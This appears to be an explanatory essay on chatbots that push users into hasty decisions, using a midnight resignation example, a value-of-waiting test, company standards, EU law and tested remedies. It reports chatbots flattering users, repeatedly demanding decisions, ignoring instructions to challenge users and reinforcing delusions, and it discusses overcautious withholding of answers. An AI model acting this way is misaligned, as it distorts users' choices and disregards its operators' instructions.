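If a woman tells a chatbot that her husband's face has suddenly dropped on one side and that he can't lift his left arm, the chatbot should reply "Call an ambulance now," because these are signs of a stroke. That reply is an urgent command that leaves no time for deliberation. "Send it tonight" is also an urgent command, but it is bad advice for the midnight user. So urgent phrasing isn't a fault in itself, and a filter that removed it from every reply would sometimes lead to deaths.

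The two replies differ in what the user would gain and lose by waiting.

### When waiting is worth it

Let *p*₁ be the chance that a person makes a mistake if she acts now, and *p*₂ the chance if she checks first. Let *C* be the harm from the mistake and *D* the harm from the delay.

expected loss from acting now = *p*₁ × *C*

expected loss from waiting = *p*₂ × *C* + *D*

Waiting is better when its expected loss is smaller, which means:

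(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *C* > *D*

The left side is the benefit of pausing, and the right side is the loss from pausing. If pausing can't change the chance of a mistake, it isn't worth even a small loss.

The table applies the test to three cases, using invented numbers. Putting everything in pounds is crude, but it makes the two sides comparable.

| Decision | Chance of a mistake, now and after the pause | Cost of a mistake | Value of the pause | Cost of the delay |
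|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a resignation email at midnight, or wait until 9 a.m. | 30%, then 15% | £9,000 | £1,350 | £50 |
| Call an ambulance for signs of a stroke, or wait an hour | 40%, then 20% | £200 | £40 | £3,000 |
| Invest £10,000 in an offer said to expire tonight, or wait a day | 20%, then 5% | £10,000 | £1,500 | £800 at most |

The midnight user's mistake would be to resign when she would have done better to stay or to find another job first. The £9,000 covers a lost bonus and three months without a salary, and the £50 covers one more unpleasant night. With these costs, pausing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by slightly more than half a percentage point. The estimates could be badly wrong without changing the answer.

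A real deadline could make urgent advice right. Suppose her notice has to arrive within the hour, and missing the deadline would keep her in the job for another month, which she would pay £2,000 to avoid. Waiting until morning would then cost her more than the £1,350 it is worth, so "send it tonight" is better advice than "sleep on it". She would still have time for a shorter pause. If ten minutes spent reading her contract cut the chance of a mistake from 30% to 25%, those minutes would be worth £450 and have almost no downside.

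In the stroke case, a false alarm would waste an evening at the hospital, but waiting would do far more harm if the stroke were real. Saver (2006), in *Time Is Brain—Quantified*, estimated that a typical untreated stroke from a blocked large artery ages the brain by 3.6 years every hour. The table values that hour at £5,000, a deliberately low figure, and multiplies it by the 60% chance that this is a stroke. Waiting can't rule out a false alarm, because symptoms that pass may have been a "mini-stroke", which also needs urgent care. Even if an hour's wait could rule out every false alarm, calling at once would be better whenever the chance of a stroke exceeded about 4%.

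The investment offer comes with a £1,000 bonus for anyone who joins tonight. There is an 80% chance that the deadline is real and the offer is sound, in which case the investor loses the bonus by waiting. Her expected loss from waiting is therefore £800, less than the £1,500 she gains by looking the firm up in the regulator's register and asking someone who has nothing to sell.

As in the drift-diffusion example, false urgency makes *D* look larger, and saying "no big deal" makes *C* look smaller. Reassuring the user or playing down a doubt or an objection makes *p*₁ look smaller. Escalation raises the real *C*.

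### Undoing the step and checking the deadline

How much a mistake costs depends on whether the user can undo it. If the midnight user's employer would certainly let her withdraw her resignation after an awkward conversation she would pay £100 to avoid, then *C* is £100 and the night's wait is worth only £15, so she might as well send the email. If there is a one in two chance that the employer would let her, *C* rises to £4,550 and the wait is worth about £680. Following the chatbot's advice to copy in the whole department would probably make the employer less willing to take her back.

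A woman who suspects her husband is having a stroke can cancel an ambulance, and a doctor can send him home, but nobody can restore the brain tissue he loses while she waits. Preferring the option that leaves more choices open is therefore a better rule than "when in doubt, wait", and for a stroke it means calling an ambulance at once.

An unchecked deadline should count for less than a checked one. If the investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the offer really ends tonight, the expected cost of waiting falls from £800 to £240. She can often find out more by asking the firm what happens tomorrow and whether it will extend the offer.

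The deadline may also be a sign that the offer is bad. Suppose half of all bad offers come with a deadline of tonight, but only a tenth of good ones do. By Bayes' rule, a user who thought the offer had a 20% chance of being bad should raise that to 56% on seeing such a deadline. A chatbot that turns "they told me it ends tonight" into "you only have until tonight" hides this clue by presenting the seller's claim as fact. It could instead write "the firm claims that the offer ends tonight".

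Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, least of all a chatbot that has heard only one person's account. The test is still useful because the two sides of the comparison often differ by a factor of ten or more. When they are close, the chatbot should say so.

### Signs of sound guidance

A user can't inspect whatever led a chatbot to its advice, but she can see whether the reply helps her weigh up the pause for herself. Four signs follow from the test:

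- **The reply gives a reason for haste that she can check.** "Treatment for a stroke works best in the first few hours" is such a reason. "Send it tonight" offers none.
- **The main consideration against the advice appears.** For a resignation without another job, this is the lost salary. One serious cost, stated plainly, helps more than ten minor ones that bury it.
- **The chatbot accepts "not yet" as an answer.** Repeating the question gives the user no new information about the risk or the delay. The agent in the career trial almost always asked again.
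- **It welcomes outside advice.** A sister or a lawyer may know something that lowers the chance of a mistake, and the chatbot loses nothing if the user asks them.

An emergency changes how these signs apply. If the woman says she'd like to wait and see, the chatbot shouldn't accept "not yet" and move on. It should repeat the reason, and if she is afraid of wasting the ambulance service's time, it can tell her that the call handler will decide whether to send an ambulance. This advice also satisfies the last sign, since it directs her to someone better qualified. Errors in medical triage can make a chatbot too urgent or not urgent enough, but they don't make urgent advice wrong in principle.

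A dishonest adviser could imitate some of the signs of rightly urgent advice. A seller can invent a reason for haste, so the user has to be able to check it. A token warning such as "of course there are risks, but you only live once" mentions risks without weighing them. The signs come from reasoning about the test, and nobody seems to have measured whether replies that show them lead to better decisions.

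The chatbot's reply to the midnight user, quoted near the start, fails on every sign. A sound reply might read:

> "That sounds humiliating, and I can see why you want to leave. I'd hold the email until the morning, though, because you can still send it then but you may not be able to take it back. You don't have another job yet, so I'd work out how long your savings would last and check your contract for your notice period and any bonus you'd lose. If there's a deadline tonight, we can work to it. Your sister knows you better than I do, so it may be worth asking what worries her. If you do resign, I'd send the email only to your manager."

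| Pressing reply | Sound reply | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right, and you're going to be fine" | "That sounds humiliating, and I can see why you want to leave" | This acknowledges her feelings without approving the plan or predicting the outcome |
| "A few weeks without pay is no big deal" | "Work out how long your savings would last" | She can find out how serious the loss would be |
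| "Your sister is just being cautious" | "It may be worth asking what worries her" | The sister may have a reason that neither the user nor the chatbot has considered |
| "Send it to your manager tonight" | "Hold the email until the morning", with a reason and an offer to meet any real deadline | She can judge the reason, and can correct the chatbot if waiting would cost her something |
| "Copy in the whole department" | "Send the email only to your manager" | This goes back to the step she asked about and makes it easier to withdraw |

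The sound reply still takes a position. Suppose she answers that she has been planning this since the summer, has six months' savings and has read her contract. A pause would then do little to improve her decision, and the chatbot should help her finish the email.

### What the companies' standards cover

Two company documents and two European laws set standards that bear on pressing advice. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced its revision of 29 October 2026. The laws are the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and the AI Act of 2024.

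| Standard | Most relevant rule | Whether it reaches unintended pressure in ordinary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should not create false urgency or otherwise manipulate users against their interests | Yes, through its aims on confidence, sycophancy and autonomy |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Models should support people's ability to make their own choices | Yes, as a default |
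| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders must not falsely claim that an offer is available only for a very limited time | No, unless a trader is promoting, selling or supplying something |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody may use AI with manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Rarely |

Claude's constitution comes closest to naming the problem when it lists "creating false urgency" among the things Claude should by default never do to users, whatever the operator instructs. An operator is a business that builds a product on Claude, so a shop should not have Claude falsely claim that an offer ends tonight. The same list says Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk, so urgent advice such as "call an ambulance now" is required in those cases.

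Anthropic defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It's doubtful whether that covers a chatbot that writes "send it tonight" merely because its training made the phrase likely. Other parts of Anthropic's constitution for Claude apply even without such an attempt. They say Claude should not express more confidence than it has, should avoid sycophancy, and should respect users' right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning. Saying "You're going to be fine" breaches the rule on confidence even if it is said only out of habit.

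The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. By that standard, suggesting that she copy in the department is worse than writing the resignation email she asked for. Anthropic also lists irreversibility among the factors that make a harm weigh more, which matches the role of reversibility in the test.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to these aims. Sharma and colleagues found commands like "do this now" in conversations from the month before the constitution was published, so those conversations are weak evidence about how closely later models follow it.

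Human agency is one of the five main values in OpenAI's new Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the spec that is close to the midnight case, in which ChatGPT should help a user reflect before sending an angry email they might regret. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* notes that the model should also check with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

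An earlier version from February 2025 already aimed to make ChatGPT less agreeable, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported at the time. The 2026 revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style but keeps a firmer rule on objectivity. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users can ask the model to take a particular viewpoint, but the model must not adopt one just because it guesses they want to hear it. Emphasising objectivity over style is sensible, because Cheng and colleagues found that the verdict affected people's judgement and the tone did not.

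The Spec also has red lines. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and thezvi found these principles unchanged. They cover what people do with the models, so a chatbot's careless "send it tonight" falls under the guidance on agency instead. Newsroom America describes part of that guidance as a default, which suggests that a user who wants a blunt one-line answer could still get one.

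thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email may be one of them. Most people would agree that a furious person should reread a message, but they might disagree about someone who is calm, has waited for months and wants to resign tonight. OpenAI has also said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

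### What European law covers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The seventh is falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. This is close to a definition of false urgency, but it covers only statements a trader makes in connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product.

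The ban applies if an investment firm's own chatbot falsely tells a customer that a bonus ends tonight. It doesn't cover a general assistant that urges someone to resign tonight, because the assistant isn't selling her anything. The case is less clear when a general assistant repeats the firm's false deadline in good faith. The firm has still violated the ban if it made the claim to consumers, but the assistant's developer had no part in the sale.

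The directive also bans aggressive practices, which include exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer. This could cover a persistent sales chatbot even if it never mentions a deadline. But the directive concerns decisions about products, such as whether to buy, pay or cancel, while most of the decisions people discuss with chatbots late at night are about jobs, partners and relatives.

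Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies beyond sales. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

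The law covers systems with the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can't defend itself merely by showing that it didn't want anyone to decide badly. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, because a chatbot can learn to press people when users rate such replies highly, without anyone planning it. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 suggest that the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

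The midnight user would also have to show that the chatbot's wording impaired her ability to decide, and that she would not have resigned without it. Losing a salary might count as significant harm, but an awkward text to a former partner probably wouldn't. The article seems better suited to a system built to exploit people than to an assistant whose advice is a little too pressing. That leaves ordinary pressing advice mainly to the companies' own standards, which they can change at any time.

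### Is it paternalistic to advise a pause?

A chatbot that recommends waiting until morning to send an email is also influencing the user. Silence or an even-handed list of pros and cons would influence her too, since either would probably delay the email. If every response steers her, a critic may ask why steering her towards delay is any better than steering her towards sending it.

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly distinguish pressing advice from rightly urgent advice by how it influences a person. Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. "I'd wait, because you may not be able to take it back" gives the user a claim she can consider and reject. "Send it tonight" and "sleep on it" give her no such claim on their own. A chatbot that recommends delay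 without giving a reason therefore deserves the same criticism as one that recommends equally unexplained haste.

Anthropic suggests checking whether the person would be upset to learn how the chatbot was trying to influence them. Few people would be upset to hear "I suggested waiting because this is hard to undo," but almost anyone would be upset to hear "I told you to do it tonight because you might have changed your mind by morning."

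Researchers agree less about whether a chatbot can manipulate someone without intending to. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that definition, a pressing phrase that emerged from training may be harmful without being manipulative. *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk, 2022) argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which someone tries to influence people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. That description fits a company that trains a chatbot to please users and never checks whether it gives them good reasons. The disagreement matters for blame and for the AI Act, but the midnight user doesn't need to settle it, because the value-of-waiting test doesn't depend on intentions.

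Another worry is that the chatbot may overrule an adult for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a bystander may pull someone back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him choose. Resigning is a risk, and a chatbot has time to give a warning, so it should tell the midnight user what she might lose. It would go too far if it refused to write her resignation email until she had slept.

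Anthropic and OpenAI take much the same view. Anthropic writes that Claude can express concern about a risky personal venture but should respect that the decision belongs to the person. In March 2026, OpenAI cited human autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. Respect for autonomy can therefore be a reason to write the email as well as a reason to question it.

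Clubic describes an example in the new Model Spec that is meant to satisfy both demands. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask once whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they do. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what its users really want. This case is easier than the resignation because the user made the rule and can set it aside, while the user in the resignation case has asked nobody to restrain her.

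The objection is strongest for people who are already stuck. Anthropic encourages Claude to treat a reply as a policy by imagining 1,000 different people who might send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a resignation email at midnight, and the figures in the table hold for them on average. Advising them to wait would prevent 150 mistakes, saving £1.35 million, while the unpleasant nights would cost £50,000. But if 100 of them have wanted to leave for years, and the advice gives each an excuse to stay another six months at a cost of £500 a month, those 100 would lose £300,000 in total.

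The policy still comes out about £1 million ahead overall, but it leaves 100 people worse off. The chatbot can often identify them by asking, "How long have you been thinking about this?" If someone answers "three years", the useful advice may be to choose a date and keep to it. Anthropic also warns against rigid rules for a related reason. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Training it always to advise users to sleep on a decision could have the same effect.

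Some people are in danger and don't mention it. A woman who asks whether to leave her partner tonight might be tired after an argument, or he might have threatened her. If he has, the danger of waiting a night could outweigh anything she might learn by waiting, and advising her to talk it over with him could make things worse. If the conversation doesn't make clear which is true, a chatbot should ask whether she is safe before it recommends a pause. If she isn't, it should tell her to go somewhere safe now and give her the number of a service that can help her leave safely.

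Other adults just want a direct answer. Anthropic accepts this and lists vague answers, needless warnings and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions among the ways Claude can fail. But a direct answer can still recommend waiting. "I wouldn't send it tonight, because you haven't checked what you'd lose" is as blunt as "send it", and it takes about three seconds to read. If the user replies that they have heard the reason and want to go ahead, the chatbot has no good reason to ask them to wait again.

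## Ways to restore the pause, and how well they work

A company can counter chatbot advice that rushes users by training the model differently, giving it instructions, checking each reply before the user sees it, or changing the app around the conversation. Users can also change what they ask and what they do with the answer. So far, researchers have mostly measured what chatbots write and rarely whether users wait before acting.

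### Retraining the model

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to change how Claude gives personal advice by retraining it. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations on its Claude website from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of the 38,000, followed by relationships (12%) and money (11%).

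An automatic grader, also a Claude model, then checked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. One of Anthropic's examples of a failure is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

| Conversations asking for personal guidance | Share with sycophancy |
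|---|---|
| All subjects | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back against Claude | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

The overall rate of 9% isn't directly comparable to the endorsement rate of about 87% that Cheng and colleagues found for general advice, because they counted every explicit approval, deserved or not, while Anthropic counted only what its grader rated as excessive. Anthropic also used one of its own models to grade another, though its staff checked a small number of the grades by hand.

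Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which counts giving way to pushback as sycophancy, and that can happen only when users push back. Pushback also explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average for other subjects. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18%, the extra pushback would account for only about half a percentage point of the roughly 16-point gap. Hearing only one side of a quarrel probably matters more.

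Relationships accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated on them. It collected the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to invent relationship problems. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. Users don't grade the replies, which removes the bias that comes from letting an angry user rate the answer to her own question.

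Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation from partway through, with the earlier replies presented as its own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

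In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, switched back and forth between answers when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply gave the user something new to think about, which a yes or no would not have done.

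Halving the rate on a hard test is a good result, but the retraining may account for only part of it, because Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Its announcement also gives no figure for the opposite mistake, criticising people who are right. That figure matters because a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score for sycophancy, yet it would tell the woman who wants her own bank account that she is being selfish.

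OpenAI's figures are self-reported too. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on a test designed to provoke them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study by outside researchers, found that ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions than GPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, but that updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree.

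*DelusionEval* (2026) tested more models by having each write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some harmful behaviours have become rarer in newer and larger models, according to Stanford University, but rates remain high, and within some model families the trend is reversed.

Even a low rate of sycophancy can matter in a long conversation. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, reported in The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, each conversation lasted 100 rounds. A chatbot that flattered the user in only 10% of rounds produced dangerous spirals significantly more often than an impartial one. Retraining that leaves a little sycophancy therefore protects someone who asks one question better than someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks.

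Only the company that develops a model can retrain it, and its customers may object. For example, some of ChatGPT's paying users wanted GPT-4o back.

### Instructions in the system prompt

Developers can change a system prompt in minutes and at almost no cost, so this is an obvious thing to try, but a model may not follow the new prompt. Nepal and colleagues checked for this in the career trial by comparing the agent's behavior with its instructions. The table covers Study 2.

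| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies kept to this, and 92% stayed within three sentences |
| End each activity with the scripted steps | Followed in 98% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything | Validated in 52% of turns |
| Summarise occasionally | Restated or interpreted the participant's words in 84% of turns |
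| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that can be checked from the output, and none of the rules about manner. They add that the agent may still break a rule that is easy to check. The prompt in Study 1 told the agent to ask one question at a time, but about 40% of its turns asked several. The prompt also required at least 15 participant replies per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number.

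The instruction about praise may have worked in part. The prompt in Study 1 only cautioned against overdoing positive feedback, and the agent validated in 84% of turns. With the firmer wording in Study 2, the rate was 52%. The two studies also recruited different people, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Roughly 40% of the validation in Study 2 consisted of brief openers such as "Great", so substantive praise appeared in about a third of turns.

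That praise followed about half of people's turns, whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words. It was most frequent after they committed to something, at 67% of those turns, so the agent was giving them a small reward for ending their deliberation.

Telling the agent to challenge participants seems to have had no effect. It challenged them in 1.1% of turns in Study 1, without the instruction, and in 1.2% of turns in Study 2, with it. More than half of the participants in Study 2 never received a challenge. The two human coders often disagreed about which turns counted as challenges (kappa 0.34), but they agreed that challenges were rare.

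Compliance also declined during a session. Early on, 82% of replies kept to the length limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. If other rules weaken in the same way, a prompt protects users least in the long conversations where escalation happens.

The instruction to praise less may have had more effect than the one to challenge because it is easier to get a model to stop doing something than to come up with something new. To challenge a career plan, the model has to find a weakness that the participant hasn't mentioned and raise it with someone who seems happy.

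Researchers have also tested remedies on conversations about delusions. *DelusionEval* reports that Aquilina and colleagues simulated such conversations to measure how well various interventions lower the rate of delusions. A remedy that works on these conversations may fail in ordinary advice, because delusions are easier to recognise than bad plans.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses a typical simulated test: 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user develops delusions such as being a messiah, and another model judges whether the chatbot confirms the belief. Nearly everyone would agree on the right response to these delusions, but nobody can be as confident about whether a stranger should become an accountant. For such decisions, it is unclear when a model told to be "gently challenging" should challenge the user.

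In the career trial, the agent also had to follow a long script alongside the rule about challenging users. The script required it to cover set topics in order and get a decision on each. A model that has to get three dated steps from someone has little room to question whether the steps are a good idea. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might follow the same prompt better.

Simulations may also make a remedy look more effective than it is. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between ChatGPT's ordinary interface and the API that researchers normally use for automated tests. An instruction that works well in a simulation needs another test in the product people use.

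The Stanford team behind the endorsement experiments reported early on that telling a model to begin its reply with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical. This could work because each word a model writes influences the words that follow, so a sceptical opening makes a sceptical reply more likely. Anyone can check that a reply begins with those words, though this doesn't show that the rest is more critical. The finding needs to be tested on personal advice before anyone relies on it, and the test should count how often the model becomes critical of people who are right.

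### Checking each reply before the user sees it

Since the agent ignored some instructions, Nepal and colleagues suggest enforcing a few rules from outside the model. They propose a budget for decision demands:

1. The agent asks for each decision once. "Both", "I'm not sure" and "I'd like to decide later" all count as answers.
2. It never praises an option in the same turn in which it asks the user to choose.
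3. It saves pulling the choices together for a written summary at the end of the session.

Software could apply these rules without changing the model. The chatbot would draft a reply, and a second model would label whether the chatbot is asking for a decision, whether it has asked for that decision before, and whether the draft contains praise. If the draft broke a rule, the chatbot would rewrite it. Suppose the midnight user has answered "So, are you sending it?" with "I don't know". The check would block "Be honest, what does your gut tell you?" and allow "That's fine, you can still send it tomorrow."

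The labelling is feasible, because the language model that coded the trial's conversations agreed closely with people about decision demands and praise. But Nepal and colleagues didn't test the budget, and its first rule would probably have only a modest effect. Only about one demand in seven was a repeat, so asking once would have cut the average from 10.1 demands per participant to roughly 8.7. Later doubt was associated with the total number of demands. To lower that total much further, the designers would have to rewrite the activities to call for fewer decisions.

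The second rule would have changed many more turns, since 45% of the demands came with praise. It would make the agent's questions more neutral, but the trial provides no evidence that removing praise would have reduced anyone's doubts.

The budget also needs an exception for emergencies such as a suspected stroke, when the chatbot shouldn't accept "I'm not sure" as an answer.

Neither prompt made the agent challenge users. To add challenges, Nepal and colleagues suggest a separate critic pass, in which a second model's only job is to raise one counterpoint per session and the system logs how many reach the user. They didn't test this either. One counterpoint per session would be more than five times as many as the agent produced by itself. It is unclear whether participants would have benefited. How often the agent challenged them didn't predict any of the outcomes, but challenges were so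 rare that the data could hardly have shown an effect.

The closest test of a critic used factual questions rather than requests for advice. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes a system with three parts. One identifies the tactics a user is using to persuade the model, another restricts which parts of the context the model can use when the risk of sycophancy is high, and the third, the critic, rejects sycophantic drafts and triggers a rewrite. The test used 437 adversarial questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions.

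| Model | Sycophantic answers without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 14.2% |

These are large reductions, but the three parts worked together, so the auditor's contribution is unknown. A critic can also recognise a false answer to a factual question far more easily than it can judge whether someone should resign. When reviewing advice, it would do better to look for things it can check in the text, such as an instruction to act tonight that gives no reason.

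Shah also describes a pattern in which models validate users before correcting them. The order matters because a tired person skimming the reply may stop reading at "you're right" and miss the correction.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) tries a lighter approach that needs no second draft. Before each reply, the model receives a score for how delusional the user's latest message is, with instructions to respond accordingly. A similar score could warn a model that a user is about to take an irreversible step, although nobody seems to have tried this.

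A critic makes every reply slower and more expensive because it needs at least one more run of a model. A critic that must produce one counterpoint per session will sometimes produce a weak one, and users who see several of those may learn to skip the counterpoints.

### Reminders and withheld answers

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would gently suggest a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss the reminder with one click. It may help someone who has lost track of time, but session length is a poor guide to when a person is about to act. The median session in the career trial lasted 20 minutes, and the midnight user might go from her first message to a finished email in five. A reminder would be more useful when a user asks for a resignation letter than after a fixed time.

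Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors to take a break, and that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The law is aimed at long attachments among teenagers, and wouldn't help an adult about to send a resignation email. Telling users that they are talking to a machine also seems unlikely to protect their judgement, since it didn't help in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment.

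No published test seems to show whether break reminders change people's decisions. Georgetown Law (2025) argues that companies should publish safety data using consistent criteria and track harms over time so the public can see whether they are declining. For break reminders, that would mean at least reporting how many people stop when they see one and how many of those return within a few minutes.

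OpenAI's August 2025 announcement also covered what it called high-stakes personal decisions. ChatGPT was now supposed to respond to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by helping the user think it through, asking questions and weighing pros and cons, instead of giving an answer.

This goes further than softening the tone, because it removes the verdict, which produced nearly all of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment. It also gives the user considerations she may have missed. But the questions can turn into demands. Asking "What would you miss about him?" helps someone deliberate, while asking "So which matters more to you?" three times recreates the pressure of the career trial.

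Withholding the verdict also has drawbacks. The objection about paternalism applies when a user has thought for months and wants an opinion but gets questions instead. Some people have nobody else to ask. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. A chatbot that only answers them with questions leaves them worse off than one that gives a careful view and its reasons. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on how often ChatGPT now withholds a verdict, or on what users do next.

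### Making people think before they see the advice

Outside chatbots, researchers have tested interfaces that delay a machine's advice. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates by swapping an ingredient. A simulated AI gave them suggestions, which were sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

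These designs reduced how often people went along with wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. A company that follows its users' ratings would tend to remove a forced pause, and training a chatbot on ratings favours advice like "send it now" over "sleep on it" for much the same reason.

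In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used a similar task and tested leaving out the recommendation. People who received only the AI's explanation and had to decide for themselves made better decisions than people without help, and also learned something about nutrition. People who received both a recommendation and an explanation also made better decisions than people without help, but didn't learn. This supports replies that give reasons and leave the conclusion to the user, such as "check whether you'd lose a bonus".

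Thinking first can backfire, though. Fogliato and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. Writing down an answer seems to have made them defend it, much as Kruglanski and Webster's account of freezing would predict.

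A forced pause that ends with a firm view could therefore discourage users from checking the decision again. For the midnight user, "write down whether you think you should resign" may be a worse exercise than "write down what you don't know yet", because the second leaves her with questions and no position to defend.

All three experiments used tasks with correct answers and little emotion. A 30-second wait gives someone time to look at a plate of food again, but it won't calm a person whose manager has humiliated her. The results are a good reason to test such delays in chatbots that give personal advice, but they provide little evidence about how long the delays should be.

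### What users can do themselves

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, knowing that chatbots flatter people made dangerous spirals rarer but didn't prevent them. The Decoder also describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He recognised that it was flattering him but was still taken in. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut off contact with his family, the people most likely to have objected.

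Users therefore do better to bring in something from outside the conversation than to read each reply more suspiciously. In Anthropic's sample of personal guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. The true share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to tell Claude.

The routine below draws on the evidence about each kind of wording. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

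1. If someone may be in danger, get help now and skip the other steps.
2. Before asking the chatbot, write down one thing you don't know yet. Leave out what you think the answer is.
3. Ask "What two things should I check before I do this?" rather than "Am I right?" You can see at a glance whether the reply contains two things.
4. Turn off the chatbot's memory, open a new conversation and tell the story from the other person's side. If the chatbot now agrees with them, its agreement with you was worth little.
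5. Look up one fact outside the chat, and ask one person who is free to disagree with you.
6. If the step is hard to undo and waiting does little harm, leave it until the morning. Most email programs can hold a message until a time you choose.

Someone who has already done these things doesn't need to repeat them, and for a person who checks compulsively, repeating them could make the problem worse.

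The midnight user could complete the steps in about fifteen minutes. In the fourth step, she writes as the manager: "I criticised someone in a meeting today, and now she's thinking of resigning. Was I wrong?" If the chatbot reassures the manager as warmly as it reassured her, she has learned that she can't rely much on its verdict about her afternoon. She can then look up her notice period, text her sister and schedule the email for nine in the morning, which gives her time to cancel it over breakfast.
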